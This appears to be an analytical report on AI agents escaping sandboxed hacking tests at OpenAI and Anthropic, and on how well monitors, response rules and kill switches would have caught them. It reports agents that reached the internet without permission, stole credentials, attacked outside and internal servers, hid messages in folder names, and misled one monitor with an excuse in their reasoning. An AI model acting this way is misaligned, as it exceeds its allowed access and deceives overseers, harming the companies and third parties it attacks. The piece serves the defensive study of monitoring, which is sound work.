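The agents first made a Hugging Face server return private settings at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. An alert more than a day earlier would have come before 04:38 on 10 July, and an agent didn't find the Hugging Face credentials until about five hours after that time. An earlier event would therefore have triggered the alert, such as the agents' first contact with the internet (00:06 on 8 July), their new message board (16:01 the same day) or an agent's takeover of the machine that contained its sandbox on 9 July. If OpenAI dates the breach from the first command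 the agents ran on Hugging Face's servers, at 16:07 on 11 July, the discovery of the credentials could also have triggered the alert.

For OpenAI's claim to be true, the monitor would only have had to detect that agents had gone beyond their limits, which would have been enough to justify stopping them. That is much easier than predicting an attack on Hugging Face.

Anthropic tested several monitors on the first three of its own incidents.

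| Monitor | Mythos 5 (malicious package) | Opus 4.7 (real company's site) | Research model (neighbouring machines) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New live monitor for sandbox escapes | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% | Denied 7% |
| After-the-fact monitor | Missed; flagged about 1% of actions | Caught; flagged about 50% during the attack | Caught, because the model wrote about the harm |

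The after-the-fact monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the agent's claim that the internet was simulated, and it did better without the reasoning. Reasoning helped monitors in the controlled tests, where it usually revealed what the agent was doing, but Mythos 5's reasoning contained an excuse. A sensible monitor would count an admission as evidence against the agent but would check an excuse against the tool outputs before accepting it.

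Anthropic also tested the classifiers that stop customers from using its models for hacking. They would have blocked all three runs within the first 7,000 tokens because the instructions described a hacking exercise, so the result is weak evidence about whether they can tell an attack on a stranger from a permitted exercise. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in hacking tests because they would flag too much.

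Auto mode refuses individual actions and lets the agent continue. In a small number of replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a refusal by trying something similar, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. If the monitor instead ended the whole run at its first alarm, even a 7% chance of an alarm at each action would stop most long attacks. If those chances were independent, an agent would have only about a 3% chance (0.93⁵⁰) of getting 50 actions past the monitor. But a false alarm would also end the run. The Mythos 5 run had nearly 1,900 actions, and a monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless action in 1,000 would end about 85% of harmless runs of that length.

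### Testing with hindsight

Tests on past incidents can make a monitor look better than it is. The designers know what the incident looked like, so they know which signs to list and how sensitive to make the monitor. If the monitor is built on a newer model, that model's training data may include accounts of the incident. Every test transcript contains an attack, so a monitor that paged staff about every run would get a perfect score. When they published these results, neither company reported how often the same monitors would have stopped harmless runs.

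Anthropic built a live monitor after the three incidents to detect this kind of behaviour, and it caught all three. Auto mode, which Anthropic had built for everyday coding, would have stopped two. The comparison isn't quite fair, because auto mode had instructions to allow intended hacking exercises, and the research model's run looked unusually like one.

### Warnings that did not prevent the intrusion

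A test on old transcripts also does not show how people would have responded to the alert. OpenAI had three warnings in the weeks before the intrusion.

| Date | What staff noticed | Response | Time before the first breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | None reported | About 45 days |
| 27 June | A scan of the internal network, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run | About 14 days |
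| 5 July | Agents with administrator control of the package server | Staff took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July | More than 5 days |

Each of these warnings came much earlier than the one OpenAI says its new monitor would have given. By 27 June, responders knew that agents were using the package server as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. Hacking agents scan networks as part of their work, which may have made the alert look less serious than it was. When staff rebuilt the server a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realize that the message board existed or understand why it mattered.

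The repair therefore dealt with the flaws the agents had used but not with their behaviour. Staff removed a shared password and blocked the vulnerable paths. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. Less than two days after the server came back online, agents reached the internet again, and they later exploited a previously unknown flaw.

The response was also slow on 19 July, when agents attacked OpenAI's own systems. A security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43 agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, and at 15:59 they took control of an underlying server. Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. If staff had stopped the runs within two and a half hours of the alert, they could have prevented both the access to the secrets and the server takeover.

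### New response rules

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system with several stages. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute and examine the available reasoning, the tool calls and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI requires this monitoring during all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, OpenAI was monitoring every internal deployment that uses tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

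OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. If the alert suggests that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

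The pause relies on Control Room, a system OpenAI introduced in November. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job gets an identification number, which the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before it produces any output. Once someone cancels the number, the job gets no more output from the model, though the change can take up to 35 seconds to reach every machine because the software stores recent permissions to save time. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests by default. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the rest of the job's code may keep running, so a script the agent has already started might still do damage.

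If each step takes as long as the rules allow, about 61 minutes pass between detection and the halt. In the Hugging Face attack, an agent had prepared the file that exposed the server's private settings by 03:12 on 11 July, 86 minutes before it worked. If a monitor had detected the file at once, the halt would have come about 25 minutes before the file worked. Agents had prepared the later attack, which ran commands on the server, by 15:31, 36 minutes before it succeeded, so even with immediate detection the halt would have come about 25 minutes too late. To prevent an attack like the second one, staff would have to respond faster than the rules require, act on an earlier warning or use a blocking monitor.

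Anthropic now runs a classifier during its internal hacking tests that looks for attempts to escape the test environment or unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Before July, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has built a similar classifier for training, with changes meant to avoid teaching models to evade it. Anthropic also asks outside testers to monitor reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and to give the monitor details of which systems the agent may access. Without that information, the monitor can't recognise when an agent has crossed the limits of the exercise.

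A case from September shows that the 30-minute rule was not enough without a reliable way to stop the run. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that an OpenAI research model found a gap in its sandbox's internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Staff expected the run to stop automatically, and when it didn't, they were unsure whether it should have been stopped. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused some of its work with its most capable models. Control Room would have made the halt faster, but someone would still have had to order it.

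### Costs and false alarms

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors, though this varies a lot between kinds of work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say what share of its total computing it monitors. If it monitored half, monitoring would add about 10% to that total.

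Companies have published much less about the alerts. According to CIOL, OpenAI has not said how often Control Room has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms. Staff time may limit live monitoring more than computing power does. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agents a day and its monitor wrongly pages staff about one harmless run in 1,000. Staff would receive 100 false pages a day, but a team working around the clock and spending 30 minutes on each could handle only 48. The company would need three teams, or it would have to pause many harmless runs while the alerts waited.

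Measuring how many cases a monitor misses is harder still. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests using monitors' measured performance to decide how much monitoring a powerful agent needs. But IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI has acknowledged it can't yet confidently measure how often its monitor for internal coding agents misses misbehaviour in real use. The monitor is useful, since it has found cases that staff would probably have overlooked, but those cases don't show how many others it missed.

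### Methods nobody has seen before

Accounts of past incidents give designers of monitors test cases and reveal early signs of trouble, such as an agent probing a shared server because its task is impossible. They also expose weaknesses in monitors, as Anthropic discovered when Mythos 5's excuses misled one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after it failed in ways that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI turned these failures into new tests and added monitoring of whole trajectories before it restored limited access. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring a written safety argument, including an investigation of such incidents, before a training run continues.

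A monitor that looks only for known methods is easy to evade, even by accident. Until July, agents on OpenAI's package server left notes for one another in files. On 8 July they began putting messages in the names of folders, which a search of file contents would have missed. An alarm for any run that reaches the internet would work for both methods and many others, as long as the system could detect the connection. But it would go off only after the agent had reached the internet, so it could prevent only the agent's later actions.

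Reading an agent's reasoning can give an earlier warning, because an agent that invents a method often explains it before using it. On 12 May an agent needed a file it could not reach. According to OpenAI, it reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and realised that it could leave a note on the package server. It then posted the first message on what became the original board. A monitor reading this passage could have flagged it without knowing about message boards, if it had been instructed to flag any agent that planned to use a tool for something other than its purpose.

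Such a broad instruction also covers a lot of useful work, including clever shortcuts that OpenAI sometimes wants its agents to find, so it leads to false alarms. Narrower criteria produce fewer of them but are more likely to miss a new method. A new method may also involve many agents, each taking only a small step. In the Hugging Face case, one agent posted credentials and others used them, so a monitor that read each run separately would have seen only part of the attack. OpenAI plans to make unauthorised coordination between runs a reason to escalate an alert.

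The September case is the best public evidence that a monitor can catch something its designers did not plan for. The monitor was already running, and the agent found the gap by itself. But it was a single case, and the monitor detected the agent reaching the chatbot but did not predict it.

For a fairer test, designers could leave one incident out of the examples they use to build a monitor, fix the monitor's settings, and then check whether it catches that incident and how many harmless runs it stops. OpenAI and Anthropic could also try their monitors on each other's transcripts. The results would be imprecise because so few serious incidents are on record, but they would reveal more about new methods than a test on an incident the designers had already studied.
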